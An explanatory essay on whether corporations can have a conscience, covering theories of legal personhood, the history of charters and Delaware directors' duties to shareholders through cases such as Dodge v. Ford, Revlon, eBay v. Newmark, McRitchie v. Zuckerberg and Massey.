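# Corporate Charters, Duties to Shareholders and Whether a Company Can Have a Conscience

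## What a company is in law, and three ways it might lack a conscience

A business company, or corporation, is an organisation that the law treats as a person, which means it can own property, make contracts, and sue and be sued in its own name. It can also borrow and lend money, hire staff and pay taxes. *What is the point of blaming corporations?* (Child, 2022) describes a company as separate and distinct from its owners. People have complained for at least four centuries that companies have no conscience. The complaint can be about the law, about how large organisations divide up work, or about what sort of thing a company is, and people often don't make clear which they mean.

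### How a company comes into being

Founders create a company by filing a charter, a document that names the company and can also state its purpose and alter some of the default rules. In Delaware, where most of the largest American companies have their legal home, the charter is called a certificate of incorporation. The state's *General Corporation Law* lets anyone, alone or with others and wherever they live, form a corporation for "any lawful business or purposes", and no official assesses whether the business is a good idea. Under section 106, the founders and their successors are "a body corporate" from the date of filing.

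Suppose a hundred people each pay $1,000 for shares in a new bakery company. The company owns the ovens, signs the lease and owes the bank. If it fails with debts of half a million dollars, the bank can take the ovens and any remaining cash, but limited liability means each shareholder loses only the $1,000 she paid. Under a matching protection called entity shielding, a bankrupt shareholder's creditors can take her shares but not the company's ovens. Shares can therefore change hands every day without interrupting the business, and the company can continue after its founders die.

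Shareholders elect a board of directors. Under the Delaware Code, the board manages the company's business or directs its management, unless the law or the charter provides otherwise. The board appoints officers, such as the chief executive, who hire and direct everyone else. Directors owe fiduciary duties to the company and its shareholders, meaning legal duties to use power over another's affairs loyally and carefully for the other's benefit. Shareholders can vote directors out, and some major transactions need their consent, but they ordinarily cannot make the company's business decisions themselves.

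### From royal grants to a filing

For most of the history of corporations, founders had to ask a monarch, or later a legislature, to charter each one separately for a stated purpose. Elizabeth I chartered the East India Company in 1600 to trade with the East, and similar charters set up towns, colleges and charities.

One of the charities produced the leading early case. Thomas Sutton, a coal-mine owner and moneylender, left a large part of his fortune to a hospital (in the old sense, a home for the poor) and school at the London Charterhouse. His other heirs argued that the corporation meant to receive the money did not legally exist, partly because a hospital cannot have governors before there is a hospital. In 1612 the judges rejected all their arguments in the Case of Sutton's Hospital. Sir Edward Coke, who sat in the case and reported it, wrote that an intended hospital was enough.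 He also wrote that once the king has duly created a corporation, the law gives it the usual powers, such as the power to sue, buy land and use a seal, whether or not the charter lists them.

In the nineteenth century, granting charters became a standard procedure. New York passed a general incorporation act for certain manufacturers in 1811, and Britain introduced incorporation by registration in 1844 and general limited liability in 1855. By the end of the century, New Jersey and Delaware were offering charters for almost any lawful business. A charter's stated purpose, which had once limited what a company could do, became boilerplate.

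Opinions differ on whether this was a loss. *Rethinking Corporate Agency in Business, Philosophy and Law* (Mansell, Ferguson and colleagues) summarises an article by the political theorist David Ciepley, who holds that companies should provide public benefits in return for privileges such as limited liability, and reads the history of the corporate form as a gradual escape from responsibility. His view has some merit, but the old system also rewarded people with friends at court or in the legislature, and many charters carried monopolies, so a stated public purpose did not guarantee that the public gained.

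Cheap incorporation and easily traded shares also separated ownership from control. *The Modern Corporation and Private Property* (1932), by the lawyer Adolf Berle and the economist Gardiner Means, described large American companies whose shares were spread among so many holders that none of them could direct the business. Managers ran it, usually owning very little of it. This separation changes who bears the cost of acting on conscience. A shopkeeper who refuses to sell something harmful loses the profit herself, but when the manager of a public company refuses, the loss falls mostly on shareholders, who may hold different views or may never hear that the question came up.

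### Three theories of the legal person

English lawyers traditionally began the subject by saying that "persons are either natural or artificial", a statement the legal historian F. W. Maitland examined in an essay collected in *State, Trust and Corporation*. People have disagreed ever since about what an artificial person is, and three answers have become classic.

The grant theory holds that a company is created by the state and has whatever powers the state gives it. An Ohio judge, Justice Wright, still described the corporation in 1988 as "an intangible, ethereal being created by the state". The theory suits people who want to attach conditions to incorporation, but it fits less well when anyone can incorporate by filing the right document.

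The aggregate theory says a company is a convenient name for the people in it, who have pooled their property and agreed on rules for using it. That explains why courts might protect company property as they protect anyone's, since on this view it belongs to those people. But the theory does not easily explain the bakery, whose debts are not its shareholders' debts and whose shareholders may all be different people by next year, or Sutton's Hospital, which had governors but no shareholders.

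According to the real-entity theory, which the German jurist Otto von Gierke developed and Maitland brought to English readers, organised groups have a life and will of their own. On this view, such groups exist before the law recognises them, much as a newborn does. The shell company is an awkward case for the theory because it may have one shareholder, no staff and nothing resembling a group life, yet it is as much a legal person as any manufacturer.

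Everyday talk of blaming a company can also be understood in several ways. Child distinguishes those who treat it as a useful metaphor, those who think it refers to some or all of the company's members, and those who think it is literally true of the company, which is the view Child defends. The legal theories don't settle which view is right, because the law grants personality for practical reasons to things that nobody thinks can deliberate. This holds even though a real entity sounds like something one could blame and a legal fiction does not.

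The law can treat something as a person, or as a party to a lawsuit, without implying that it can feel remorse. American admiralty law lets a claimant sue a ship by name, have it seized and satisfy the debt by selling it. Many European countries recognise foundations, which consist of property set aside for a purpose and have no members. New Zealand made the Whanganui River a legal person in 2017. A group can also act without legal personality. The British railway workers' union in the Taff Vale case of 1901 was not a corporation, and it had supported a strike before the House of Lords decided that the union could be sued in its own name.

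The philosopher Jon Garthoff, whose article Mansell and colleagues also introduce, divides legal personhood into standing (roughly, having rights) and liability (roughly, having obligations). An infant has rights but no obligations, and Garthoff thinks companies are in the opposite position morally, with obligations but no rights. So "is a company a person?" is a poor question to start from. A moral agent is something that can have moral obligations and can properly be held responsible for meeting or breaching them. Whether a company is one depends on what it can do, which the register of companies doesn't record.

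### The saying about souls

The complaint that corporations have no soul began as a technical point. Church courts in the Middle Ages had been excommunicating corporations for misbehavior. According to the law professor John Coffee's *No Soul to Damn* (1981), Pope Innocent IV ended the practice in the thirteenth century, reasoning that a corporation had no soul to lose.

Coke made the same kind of point in Sutton's Hospital. He wrote that a corporation is invisible and immortal and exists only in the consideration of the law. It cannot commit treason, be outlawed or be excommunicated, "for they have no souls", and it can appear in court only through an attorney. He was listing legal procedures that require a body or a soul, not accusing the governors of a charity for the poor of heartlessness.

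A later law report credits Sir Roger Manwood, a judge under Elizabeth I, with the remark that corporations cannot be subpoenaed because they have neither conscience nor soul. The remark partly reflects the practice of the court of Chancery, which offered remedies where the ordinary law gave none. Chancery professed to act on the defendant's conscience and required answers on oath. In *McKim v. Odom*, a Maryland court later dismissed the inference about subpoenas as "an error", but the difficulty of getting a corporation to answer on oath was real. Chancery got round it by letting plaintiffs name the secretary, the bookkeeper or some other leading member as a co-defendant, so that an individual could swear to the facts.

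The most famous version of the claim that companies have no conscience is traditionally attributed to Edward Thurlow, Lord Chancellor of Great Britain in the late eighteenth century. Economic Sociology & Political Economy's *Corporations* (2022) gives two wordings with their printed sources. In the better-known one, from a history that Archibald Alison published in 1852, Thurlow asks why anyone would look for a conscience in a corporation when it has "no soul to be damned, and no body to be kicked". In the other, from John Poynder's 1844 collection of extracts, he says that corporations have neither bodies to punish nor souls to condemn, and "therefore do as they like".

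Both wordings reached print decades after Thurlow died in 1806. Poynder gives his source only as "Miscellaneous". According to samyoung.co.nz's *No body to incarcerate* (2025), Poynder's preface reserves that label for things half-remembered from past reading or for original matter. In some versions, Thurlow adds in a whisper that "by God, it ought to have both". Coffee thought this probably apocryphal, and *No body to incarcerate* reports that a 1962 edition of H. L. Mencken's dictionary of quotations attributes the line only to "an unnamed Western judge". Thurlow may well have said something of the sort, but his exact words can no longer be established.

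In Poynder's version, Thurlow is talking about deterrence, and says corporations misbehave because nobody can punish them. Only Alison's version mentions conscience, and there Thurlow says corporations lack one because they have nothing that can be threatened. That is odd, since people usually think of conscience as what keeps someone honest when nothing threatens them.

The essayist William Hazlitt had already made a fuller case in the 1820s in *On Corporate Bodies*, under the motto "Corporate bodies have no soul". His targets were town corporations, universities and royal academies, not businesses. Such bodies, he wrote, feel "neither shame, remorse, gratitude, nor goodwill", and each member takes a share of the benefit and "lays the blame, if there is any, upon the rest". Anyone who raises a scruple gets outvoted and then ostracised. Hazlitt also reported the opposing view of the politician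 George Canning, that corporate bodies behave well because their members know and watch one another, unlike the members of a mob. Hazlitt replied that thieves watch one another too, and that their honour applies to how they divide the loot, not to how they got it. It's a good reply, but it shows only that mutual scrutiny enforces whatever standard the group already has, which could be a decent one.

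### Conscience, and three arguments against it

Conscience involves three capacities: recognising that one's own conduct is wrong, letting that recognition influence what one does next, and feeling guilt. A healthy adult usually has all three, but a person can have some without the others. Someone may recognise that a lie is wrong and not care, or may stop lying on principle without feeling guilty. A company could likewise have some of these capacities and lack the rest, a possibility that people can miss when they talk about whether it has a soul.

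There are also different arguments for the claim that companies lack a conscience. The legal argument is that the law requires directors to ignore moral reasons unless acting on them is profitable. This is a claim about statutes and court rulings, so it is false for companies in any legal system that leaves directors free to act on moral reasons.

According to the argument from divided responsibility, a modern version of Hazlitt's, a large company spreads knowledge and authority so thinly that no one inside ever faces the whole moral question, so people have no occasion to use the consciences they have. Whether this is true depends on how people in organisations behave, and it could be true of one firm but not another.

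According to the argument from incapacity, a company by its nature cannot recognise wrong, be moved by it or feel anything, however enlightened the law and however well the firm is run. The law professor Albert Alschuler, quoted in the CLS Blue Sky Blog (2017), thought that blaming a corporation made no more sense than blaming "a dagger, a fountain pen, a Chevrolet". Philosophers have argued about this for decades, and Mansell and colleagues report that business ethicists have reached no consensus.

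Any one of these arguments could succeed even if the other two fail. A company might sell water heaters with a valve that occasionally scalds children, when a recall would cost more than the likely lawsuits and no safety rule requires one.

In the first case, the owner runs the firm alone, knows about the valve, is legally free to order a recall, and orders one because her conscience troubles her. If Alschuler is right, the company still has no conscience, but the owner's is enough to keep the children safe.

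Now suppose Alschuler is wrong, and a company with suitable procedures can have a conscience of its own. The law still leaves the choice open, but the firm has grown. An engineer logs the fault as a warranty matter, an accountant sees a repair cost within budget, and the board sees a quarterly total. Only the argument from divided responsibility holds here, and a rule sending every injury report straight to the board might fix the problem.

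Or suppose that rule is in place, the board has all the facts, and the valve is unacceptable under the company's own procedures, but a statute requires directors to choose whatever earns the most. Then the company has a conscience but is legally barred from acting on it, and complaints should go to the legislature.

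## What directors owe shareholders in Delaware law

The legal argument against corporate conscience depends on what the law requires of directors, and for most large American companies the relevant law is Delaware's. American courts generally decide disputes between directors and shareholders under the law of the state where the company incorporated, wherever its offices and customers are. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, had its headquarters in California, but a shareholder who sued its directors in 2022 did so in the Delaware Court of Chancery, where judges who specialise in company law decide cases without a jury.

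Delaware has about a million people and cannot make anyone use its law. Founders who dislike its rules can incorporate in any of the other forty-nine states. In *McRitchie v. Zuckerberg* (2024), the Meta case, Vice Chancellor Travis Laster observed that the state has to offer founders something they want. It offers flexible rules that give managers wide discretion to take risks while protecting investors, and it stays out of political arguments. If Delaware's judges tried to make companies kinder, the companies that objected most could leave.

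### Care and loyalty

Directors owe a duty of care and a duty of loyalty. Care means informing themselves and giving a decision proper attention. Courts review how the directors reached the decision, not whether they chose well. Loyalty means acting in good faith for the benefit of the company and its shareholders. The most familiar breach of loyalty is self-dealing, such as a director selling her own land to the company at an inflated price.

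The duty of loyalty forbids more than self-enrichment. In a 1989 case about the takeover of RJR Nabisco, Chancellor William Allen rejected the directors' argument that only a financial conflict could count as bad faith. He wrote that directors can be led astray not only by greed but also by hatred, lust, envy, revenge, shame and pride. The law professor Robert Miller extends this reasoning in *Delaware Law Requires Directors to Manage the Corporation* (2023). He argues that directors may not serve themselves because they must serve the shareholders, and that the same reason rules out serving any other interests, including those that directors "may honestly believe to be more morally worthy". A bank teller who embezzles for famine relief is still an embezzler. If Miller is right, directors also breach their duty of loyalty whenever following their conscience costs the shareholders money.

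The usual formula is that directors owe their duties to "the corporation and its stockholders". Delaware judges mostly treat the two as having the same interests, because shareholders have the residual claim, meaning they get whatever is left after the company pays everyone else. Suppose the bakery company from the previous section is worth $150,000 and owes its bank, suppliers and staff $100,000. Those creditors have contracts for fixed sums, while the shareholders' $50,000 rises and falls with the value of the business, so making the company more valuable makes the shareholders richer.

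Lenders, employees and customers have to rely on their contracts and on other laws. In Gheewalla (2007), the Delaware Supreme Court held that directors owe no fiduciary duty to creditors as such, even when the company cannot pay its debts. Creditors of an insolvent company can sue the directors on the company's behalf, because whatever value is left would now go to them, but they cannot sue for breach of a fiduciary duty owed to them directly.

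The value in question is the company's long-term value, which can differ a good deal from today's share price. Laster reasons that because a company has no expiry date and shareholders ordinarily cannot ask for their capital back, directors should manage that capital as if it will stay indefinitely. They can fund research that will take ten years to pay off, but they can also sell the company tomorrow if a buyer offers more than it will ever be worth on its own. The directors of a firm making buggy whips, for example, would have served their shareholders well by selling it before cars became common.

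### Henry Ford's dividend

The best-known statement of the shareholders' claim comes from a Michigan case. By 1916 the Ford Motor Company had a surplus of about $112 million and regularly paid large special dividends. Henry Ford, who owned 58% of the shares and dominated the board, announced that the special dividends would stop. He wanted the money for a huge new plant on the River Rouge, and he was cutting the price of a car from $440 to $360 although the company could already sell every car it made. John and Horace Dodge, who owned 10% of the company and had begun making their own cars, sued.

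In *Dodge v. Ford Motor Co.* (1919), Henry Ford could plausibly have argued that cheaper cars would bring in more customers and larger profits later. Instead, his testimony gave the judges the impression that he thought the company had made too much money and ought to share it with the public. The Michigan Supreme Court replied that a company like Ford's exists "primarily for the profit of the stockholders", and that directors could choose how to pursue that purpose but not replace it. The court ordered the company to pay a dividend of about $19 million, but refused to block the new plant because judges are not business experts.

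Ford may also have had a less generous motive, since his dividends were helping the Dodge brothers compete with him. Lawyers have argued ever since about how much the case proves. The law professor Lynn Stout urged her colleagues to stop teaching it, and another law professor, Stephen Bainbridge, replied with an article on why they should continue. The case does not bind Delaware judges, and some scholars read it as a dispute about a controlling shareholder squeezing minority shareholders. But the court stated a rule about what directors are for, and Delaware judges have since stated much the same rule.

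### What directors should do and what a judge will check

The Michigan judges ordered a dividend but left the factory alone, and Delaware judges now have terms for that kind of restraint. Laster distinguishes the standard of conduct, which is what the law says directors ought to do, from the standard of review, which is the test a court uses to decide whether they breached their duty. In many areas of law the two are the same. For example, a driver ought to take reasonable care, and a court asks whether she did. Directors ought to be careful and loyal, but a court will usually let their decisions stand if they meet a considerably lower standard.

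Courts ordinarily review directors' decisions under the business judgment rule, which Chandler (2010) describes in *eBay Domestic Holdings, Inc. v. Newmark*. The court presumes that the directors informed themselves, acted in good faith and honestly believed that they were serving the company. A shareholder can rebut the presumption by showing, for example, that most of the directors who approved the decision had a personal interest in it, did not know what they were doing, or acted in bad faith. If she can't, the decision stands as long as a judge can attribute it to "any rational business purpose".

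Courts apply two stricter tests when they have more reason for suspicion. Under enhanced scrutiny, which they use for many takeover defences, the directors must show that they had a proper aim and took reasonable steps towards it. The entire fairness test applies when a shareholder has rebutted the presumption or when the people in control stand on both sides of a deal. Under this test, the defendants must prove that the transaction was fair.

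The ordinary test is lenient for decent reasons. Judges know less about a company's business than its directors do, and a risk that failed looks worse in hindsight. Directors who had to pay for every failure would stop taking risks, including ones that shareholders would welcome. A shareholder with a little money in each of fifty companies can afford a few failures. Delaware also allows a charter to free directors from paying damages for carelessness, though not for disloyalty or bad faith.

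A director can therefore breach the standard of conduct and still win in court, for instance if she privately cared more about the town than about the shareholders but nobody could prove it.

### Selling Revlon

In 1985 Pantry Pride, a company controlled by the investor Ron Perelman, offered shareholders of the cosmetics firm Revlon $47.50 a share. Revlon's directors thought the price was too low. As one of their defences, they offered to exchange up to 10 million shares for notes, a form of company debt, with a face value of $47.50 each. Shareholders submitted 33 million shares, about 87% of the total, so Revlon could accept less than a third of them. Many shareholders probably ended up holding both Revlon shares and notes.

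Pantry Pride raised its bid to $53 and later to $56.25. The board preferred the investment firm Forstmann Little, which offered $57.25 on terms that discouraged higher bids. Forstmann also promised to support the value of the notes, whose market price had been falling.

The Delaware Supreme Court approved Revlon's early defences but rejected its deal with Forstmann. It held that once the directors had decided to sell the company, they became "auctioneers charged with getting the best price for the stockholders". The directors had instead bargained partly for the noteholders, whose contract already set out what Revlon owed them.

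Lawyers mostly cite *Revlon* (1986) for this rule about auctions, but the court also stated the rule that applies the rest of the time. A board may consider other groups "provided there are rationally related benefits accruing to the stockholders". As a continuing business, Revlon could have treated its lenders generously because it would want to borrow again. But shareholders who were about to be bought out for cash would gain nothing from Revlon's future borrowing, and so nothing from that generosity. The auction rule is therefore the ordinary rule applied to a company whose present shareholders no longer have a stake in its long term.

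Unhappy noteholders had been threatening to sue the directors, and the court remarked that the directors were the main beneficiaries of the Forstmann deal because it let them escape that liability. This makes the case an imperfect example of directors losing because they were kind.

### The craigslist mission

The founders of craigslist come closer to being directors with a conscience. Craig Newmark started an email list of San Francisco events that grew into the most-used classified advertising site in the United States. He and the chief executive, James Buckmaster, regarded the business as a community service. They ran it from an old Victorian house with about thirty-four employees and charged for almost nothing except job advertisements in some cities and apartment listings in New York.

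In 2004 a third shareholder, who wanted craigslist to make more money, sold his stake to eBay. eBay paid $32 million, half to him and $8 million each to Newmark and Buckmaster. Newmark then owned 42.6% of craigslist, Buckmaster 29% and eBay 28.4%. Their agreement allowed eBay to compete with craigslist, but eBay would lose some of its contractual rights if it did. In 2007 eBay launched a rival site in the United States.

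Newmark and Buckmaster asked eBay to sell its shares, and eBay refused. After consulting their lawyers for six months, they took three steps as directors. They changed the way shareholders elected the board, so that eBay could no longer fill a seat with its votes alone. They offered new shares to any shareholder who gave craigslist a right of first refusal over the shares it already held, and accepted the offer themselves, which cut eBay's stake to 24.9%. They also adopted a poison pill, a device that dilutes the holding of anyone who acquires more than a set fraction of a company. The pill kept eBay from buying more shares and made it impractical for eBay to sell its stake as a single block.

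Chancellor William Chandler upheld the change to elections and struck down the other two measures. The founders defended the pill as a way to protect craigslist's public-service culture after their deaths, when their heirs might sell to a buyer like eBay. Chandler found that they had made no serious attempt to prove that this culture made the shares more valuable, and that they had adopted the pill to punish eBay for competing. He added that the pill would not have served its stated purpose, since the founders could preserve the culture for as long as they held a majority, whoever owned eBay's shares.

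Chandler also said that he admired the founders' wish to serve communities, but that they had chosen to form a for-profit company and had accepted millions of dollars from a shareholder who might want a return. Directors of such a company have to promote its value for the shareholders. "The 'Inc.' after the company name has to mean at least that", he wrote. Nobody could have objected if Newmark and Buckmaster had been the only shareholders.

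The ruling did not make craigslist charge for its free listings. eBay had challenged the three measures, not the business model, and Chandler noted that under the business judgment rule a court will not question a rational belief that charitable gifts, higher wages or a particular corporate culture will eventually increase profits. Buckmaster had testified that the business succeeded because of its community mission. His claim is plausible, since brokers paid to advertise on craigslist because the free listings had attracted so many users. The founders lost under enhanced scrutiny, which required them to justify the measures. If eBay had attacked the free listings instead, it would have had to prove its case, and the founders might well have won.

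### Whose losses count at Meta

Most of the money invested in large companies today comes through funds that hold shares in hundreds of them. James McRitchie, the shareholder who sued Meta's directors, based his case on this. Institutions owned 75% of Meta's publicly traded shares, and a diversified investor depends on the health of the whole economy. If Meta gains a dollar by doing two dollars of damage to other companies, such an investor may lose money overall.

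Damage of this kind is an externality, meaning a cost or benefit that falls on people other than those who carry on the activity. McRitchie's complaint, which relied on press reports about leaked company documents, alleged that Meta's business created many externalities. According to the complaint, internal reports found that Instagram worsened body-image problems for one in three teenage girls, and a change to Facebook's algorithm raised engagement while making discussion on the site angrier. Meta had pointed to $5 billion of spending on safety, but it spent $44 billion in 2021 buying back its own shares. Laster dismissed the claim before trial even though he assumed the allegations were true, as judges do at that stage, so no court decided whether they were.

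Meta's directors did not deny running the company for the benefit of Meta alone, but said Delaware law required them to, and Laster agreed. Directors owe their duties to people only as holders of shares in that particular company. No Delaware court had said so outright, because nobody had thought it necessary, but earlier decisions made sense only on that assumption. The Supreme Court told Revlon's directors to disregard the noteholders, even though many noteholders were probably shareholders too. In *Nemec v. Shrader* (2010), a company bought back retired executives' shares at $162.46 each shortly before a sale that brought the remaining shareholders about $700 a share. The court held that the directors owed the retirees no fiduciary duty over the buyback, which the company had a contractual right to make.

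Laster bases the directors' duty on what shareholders entrust to the company, which is their capital and not "their hopes and dreams". On his account, directors serve shareholder value, the financial worth of shares in one company, rather than shareholder welfare, which covers everything the shareholders care about, including moral concerns. Even if every shareholder in Meta cared more about teenagers than about dividends, the directors' duty would still concern the dividends, unless the shareholders changed the charter or turned Meta into a public benefit corporation, whose directors must balance profit against other interests.

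McRitchie also asked Laster to change the law if it was against him. As a trial judge, Laster could not depart from Supreme Court decisions, but he considered the proposal and found problems with it. He cited the law professors Marcel Kahan and Edward Rock, who point out that what suits a diversified investor can be bad for the public. Someone who owns shares in every airline might like them all to run fewer flights and charge more. Laster said he "would like to live in" the world without externalities that McRitchie wanted, but he thought regulation and taxes were better tools for dealing with them.

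He argued that directors can and should still consider their company's effects on workers, customers and the wider economy, including any harm, because a company that makes itself a pariah will struggle to create lasting value for anyone. But they must treat those effects as relevant to the company's value, not as reasons in their own right.

### A cleaner process for $10 million

Laster illustrates externalities with a factory that can use a dirty process or a cleaner one that costs, say, $10 million more. Both processes are legal, the directors have no personal stake in either, and nobody is trying to buy the company.

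In one version, the board reads a report on the company's reputation that estimates a 20% chance of a damaging pollution scandal, at a cost of $60 million. The dirty process therefore carries an expected loss of $12 million, and the board spends $10 million on the clean process to avoid it. A shareholder who sues will almost certainly lose, even if she finds an expert who puts the chance of a scandal at 5%, which would reduce the expected loss to $3 million and make the clean process a $7 million mistake. The judge won't choose between the two estimates, because the directors had the right aim and a rational way of pursuing it. The rule would also have protected them if they had believed the second expert and chosen the dirty process, so it allows directors to protect the river but doesn't require them to.

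If the minutes record a vote for the clean process but no reason for it, the directors will probably still win. The shareholder has to overcome the presumption of good faith, and silence does not prove bad faith. The judge can easily think of a business purpose, such as attracting staff or getting ahead of stricter rules. The main danger is that somebody finds emails in which the directors gave their real reasons.

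Finally, suppose the chair announces that the clean process will cost the shareholders $10 million, that the company will get nothing for it, and that the board does not care. The directors will probably lose the shareholder's lawsuit, because they have admitted that they were not trying to benefit the company. The presumption of good faith no longer applies, and they have to show that the decision was entirely fair to the company, which is difficult after saying that the company gets nothing. A court could stop the project or make them repay the money. Laster noted in the Meta case that a charter clause excusing careless directors would not have helped Meta's board if it had pursued the wrong objective, since that could amount to bad faith.

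This last outcome is probable rather than certain, because none of the leading cases involved independent directors of a healthy business spending its money solely to spare strangers some harm. Ford and the craigslist founders controlled their companies, and each was fighting a minority shareholder who was also a competitor. Revlon was up for sale.

The pollution and the price are the same in all three versions, so the result depends on what the directors were trying to do and what anyone can prove about it. This gives directors more room to act on conscience than slogans about profit suggest. A director whose conscience led her to ask about the clean process has done nothing wrong if she also honestly expects it to be profitable. People readily believe that doing the right thing will be profitable, and over a long enough period they are sometimes correct.

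Delaware law is therefore less strict than the statute imagined earlier for the water heater maker, which forced the board to choose whatever earned the most. A Delaware board could order the recall to protect the company's reputation. But if no safety law required the recall, and the directors honestly concluded that it would lose money after counting everything, including reputation, they could not order it merely because scalding children is wrong. The legal argument holds only in that case.

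### The quarrel over whether this is a duty

In *The Shareholder Value Myth* (2012), Stout argues that directors have no duty to maximise shareholder value. As long as they do not enrich themselves, she writes, they may run a public company to make good products, protect employees or serve the public. Chasing shareholder value is "a managerial choice, not a legal requirement". She also thinks it is a bad choice, and begins with the Deepwater Horizon disaster of 2010, when BP's attempts to save about $1 million a day on an oil well ended with eleven people dead and nearly $100 billion lost from the company's market value.

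Leo Strine, a former chief justice of Delaware, thinks this misstates the law. In articles that Laster quotes at length, Strine says directors must make the shareholders' interests their sole end and may consider other interests only as a means to it. He wanted people to stop expecting restraint from companies built to seek profit, and to pass stronger laws protecting workers and the environment instead. Since leaving the bench, he has also shown more sympathy for reforming corporate law, partly because he thinks companies have used their power to weaken the regulation he was counting on.

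Bainbridge also defends the duty, and Miller, who agrees with his conclusions, defends it emphatically. Miller writes that a lawyer who told directors they could knowingly choose a course that was worse for shareholders in the long run would be committing malpractice. He can cite *Revlon*, *eBay* and a long line of cases before and after them. Stout and others had relied on *Unocal*, a 1985 takeover case in which the Delaware Supreme Court let directors consider the effect of a bid on creditors, customers, employees and "perhaps even the community generally". But eight months later, in *Revlon*, the same court explained that directors may consider these groups only if doing so brings some benefit to shareholders.

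The two sides also disagree about enforcement. Stout's allies say that directors can nearly always justify a decision by its long-run benefits, and that courts nearly always accept the justification. In their favourite example, the Delaware courts let Time's board turn down a cash offer of $200 a share from Paramount, far above the market price, in order to combine with Warner. Miller answers that the standard of review is more lenient than the standard of conduct, so we should expect some directors to break the rule and win in court. He also says that a rule remains law even when people can evade it, just as perjury is still a crime even though it is hard to prove.

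This is reasonable, but it makes Miller's rule hard to test. When directors sacrifice shareholders' interests, a loss in court is taken to confirm the rule, while a win is put down to the court's leniency. The best evidence for the rule comes from cases where directors were open about their aims. Ford more or less admitted that he wanted to share profits with the public, and the craigslist founders said they did not want to maximise profits. In both cases the judges treated the admission as a serious problem, which makes little sense if directors are free to choose their own goals.

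Miller is less convincing when he says that directors could get around the rule only by falsifying minutes and lying under oath. The directors who recorded no reason for the clean process told no lies, and neither did those who talked themselves into the 20% estimate because they were fond of the river. He is right that even a remote threat of a lawsuit can change behaviour, since a 1% chance of having to repay $10 million is an expected cost of $100,000. But the threat will also change how directors write their minutes.

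Jeffrey Lipshaw's *The False Dichotomy of Corporate Governance Platitudes* (2021) argues that both sides of the debate over whom a company serves are wasting their time. Lipshaw spent more than twenty-five years as a corporate lawyer and company officer before he became a professor. He was responding to a 2019 statement from the Business Roundtable, an association of large American companies. The statement, signed by 181 chief executives, dropped the group's earlier language about a corporation's primary purpose being to serve shareholders. The change caused a fuss, but Lipshaw thought it described what managers already did. Bainbridge often asks what a board should do about an obsolete plant when closing it helps shareholders and ruins a town. Lipshaw compares this to the philosophers' puzzle about a runaway trolley, and says managers seldom face such a stark choice. Courts decide real cases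 under the business judgment rule, and accept almost any division of the gains that directors can connect to the good of the business. Lipshaw says that, compared with this rule, maxims about whom the company serves are meaningless more than wrong.

He is probably right about most boards most of the time. But the maxim contributed to the ruling in *eBay*, and it decides the case of the chair who doesn't care. It also explains why a company's lawyer would try to stop the chair from making that announcement.

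This disagreement is partly about law and partly about the meaning of "maximise". Delaware's judges do tell directors to aim at shareholder value. Stout is therefore wrong about Delaware when she writes that American corporate law has never required directors to maximise shareholders' wealth, at least if "maximise" describes what directors must aim at. She was writing about the whole country, though, and some states have statutes that let directors weigh other groups' interests. If "maximise" describes a result, she is right, because no shareholder wins a case just by showing that another plan would have earned more. She is also right that directors have no general duty to raise today's share price, the practice her book mostly attacks, and Miller doesn't say they do.

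Elsewhere Stout makes the narrower claim that directors have no *enforceable* duty to maximise profits. This is nearly true for a board that gives business reasons for its decisions. Courts enforce the duty mainly against people who admit breaching it, so whether to call it a duty is largely a choice of words. The choice could still matter to a conscientious director, who may want to know what the law requires of her as well as what she could do without being held liable.

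### Keeping politics out

Shareholder primacy, the view that directors should put shareholders first, is appealing partly because it seems to keep companies out of politics. Directors with a single financial goal don't need a policy on climate change and can leave that to people whom voters can remove. Laster quotes Kahan and Rock asking why shareholders would agree on solutions to social problems when the same people cannot agree as citizens.

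The law professor Ann Lipton has argued that shareholder primacy cannot keep politics out of business. A dispute over American pension funds, which Miller describes in a footnote, gives some reason to think she is right. In 2020 the Trump administration told managers of private pension plans to base their investment decisions solely on financial considerations. The Biden administration revised the rule in 2022. The new version still tied decisions to risk and return, but allowed managers to count the economic effects of climate change as part of these. Congress voted to overturn it, but President Biden vetoed the measure. Both administrations had told managers to protect the plans' financial interests, but the two parties disagreed about what that involved.

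The directors choosing between the two factory processes have the same difficulty. Whether the clean one is worth $10 million depends on whether a future government will tighten pollution rules, whether juries will turn against polluters, and whether customers will care or be annoyed with companies that do. A director who wants to maximise long-term value has to forecast all of this, and her political views may affect her forecast.

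## Obeying the law, other countries' rules and purposes written into the charter

Directors of a Delaware company with a standard charter are not allowed to recall a water heater merely because scalding children is wrong, if they honestly expect the recall to lose money. This restriction does not apply when a safety law requires the recall, and many companies have a different kind of charter or are governed by other law.

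### Profitable crimes

Suppose a safety rule does require the recall, which would cost $5 million, and the company's lawyers expect that ignoring the rule would lead to about $1 million in fines and settlements. If the directors' only duty were to make shareholders richer, they would have to ignore the rule. The law professors Frank Easterbrook and Daniel Fischel came close to endorsing this in 1982. Writing about economic regulation such as antitrust law, they treated the penalty for breaking a rule as a measure of how much Congress wants companies to sacrifice to follow it. On that view, managers should break a rule when doing so is profitable even after paying the penalty.

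Delaware law forbids this. Strine (2011) explained why in *In re Massey Energy Company Derivative and Class Action Litigation*, an opinion he wrote while still a trial judge. Massey was a coal company whose chief executive, Don Blankenship, thought he knew more about mine safety than the government's inspectors did. In 2005 he told his superintendents to ignore anyone who asked them to do anything except "run coal". His example of such a request was building overcasts, which are part of a mine's ventilation system. A week later he wrote again to deny putting profits ahead of safety. A fire killed two Massey miners in 2006, and the company pleaded guilty to wilfully violating safety standards. In April 2010 an explosion at its Upper Big Branch mine killed twenty-nine.

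Shareholders sued the directors on the company's behalf for failing to make a good-faith effort to obey the safety laws. Meanwhile the board agreed to sell Massey to a competitor, Alpha Natural Resources. The shareholders asked Strine to block the sale because their claims against the directors would pass to Alpha along with everything else Massey owned. He refused, but he thought the claims were strong enough to survive a motion to dismiss.

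His reasoning starts from the charter. Delaware allows people to form a corporation only for "lawful business" carried on by "lawful acts". A director who knowingly makes the company break the law is therefore using it for something the state never authorised, and that is disloyal to the company however much its shareholders gain. "Delaware law does not charter law breakers", Strine wrote. Directors who dislike a law can lobby to change it, but until it changes they have to try in good faith to comply. The water heater company's directors would have to order the recall, even though they could save $4 million by not doing so.

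Taken literally, the rule covers even trivial offences. A courier firm that budgets for parking tickets knowingly breaks the law for profit, though it is hard to imagine a judge calling its directors disloyal. The rule also holds directors only to the standards the legislature has set, so it does not help the children where no law protects them.

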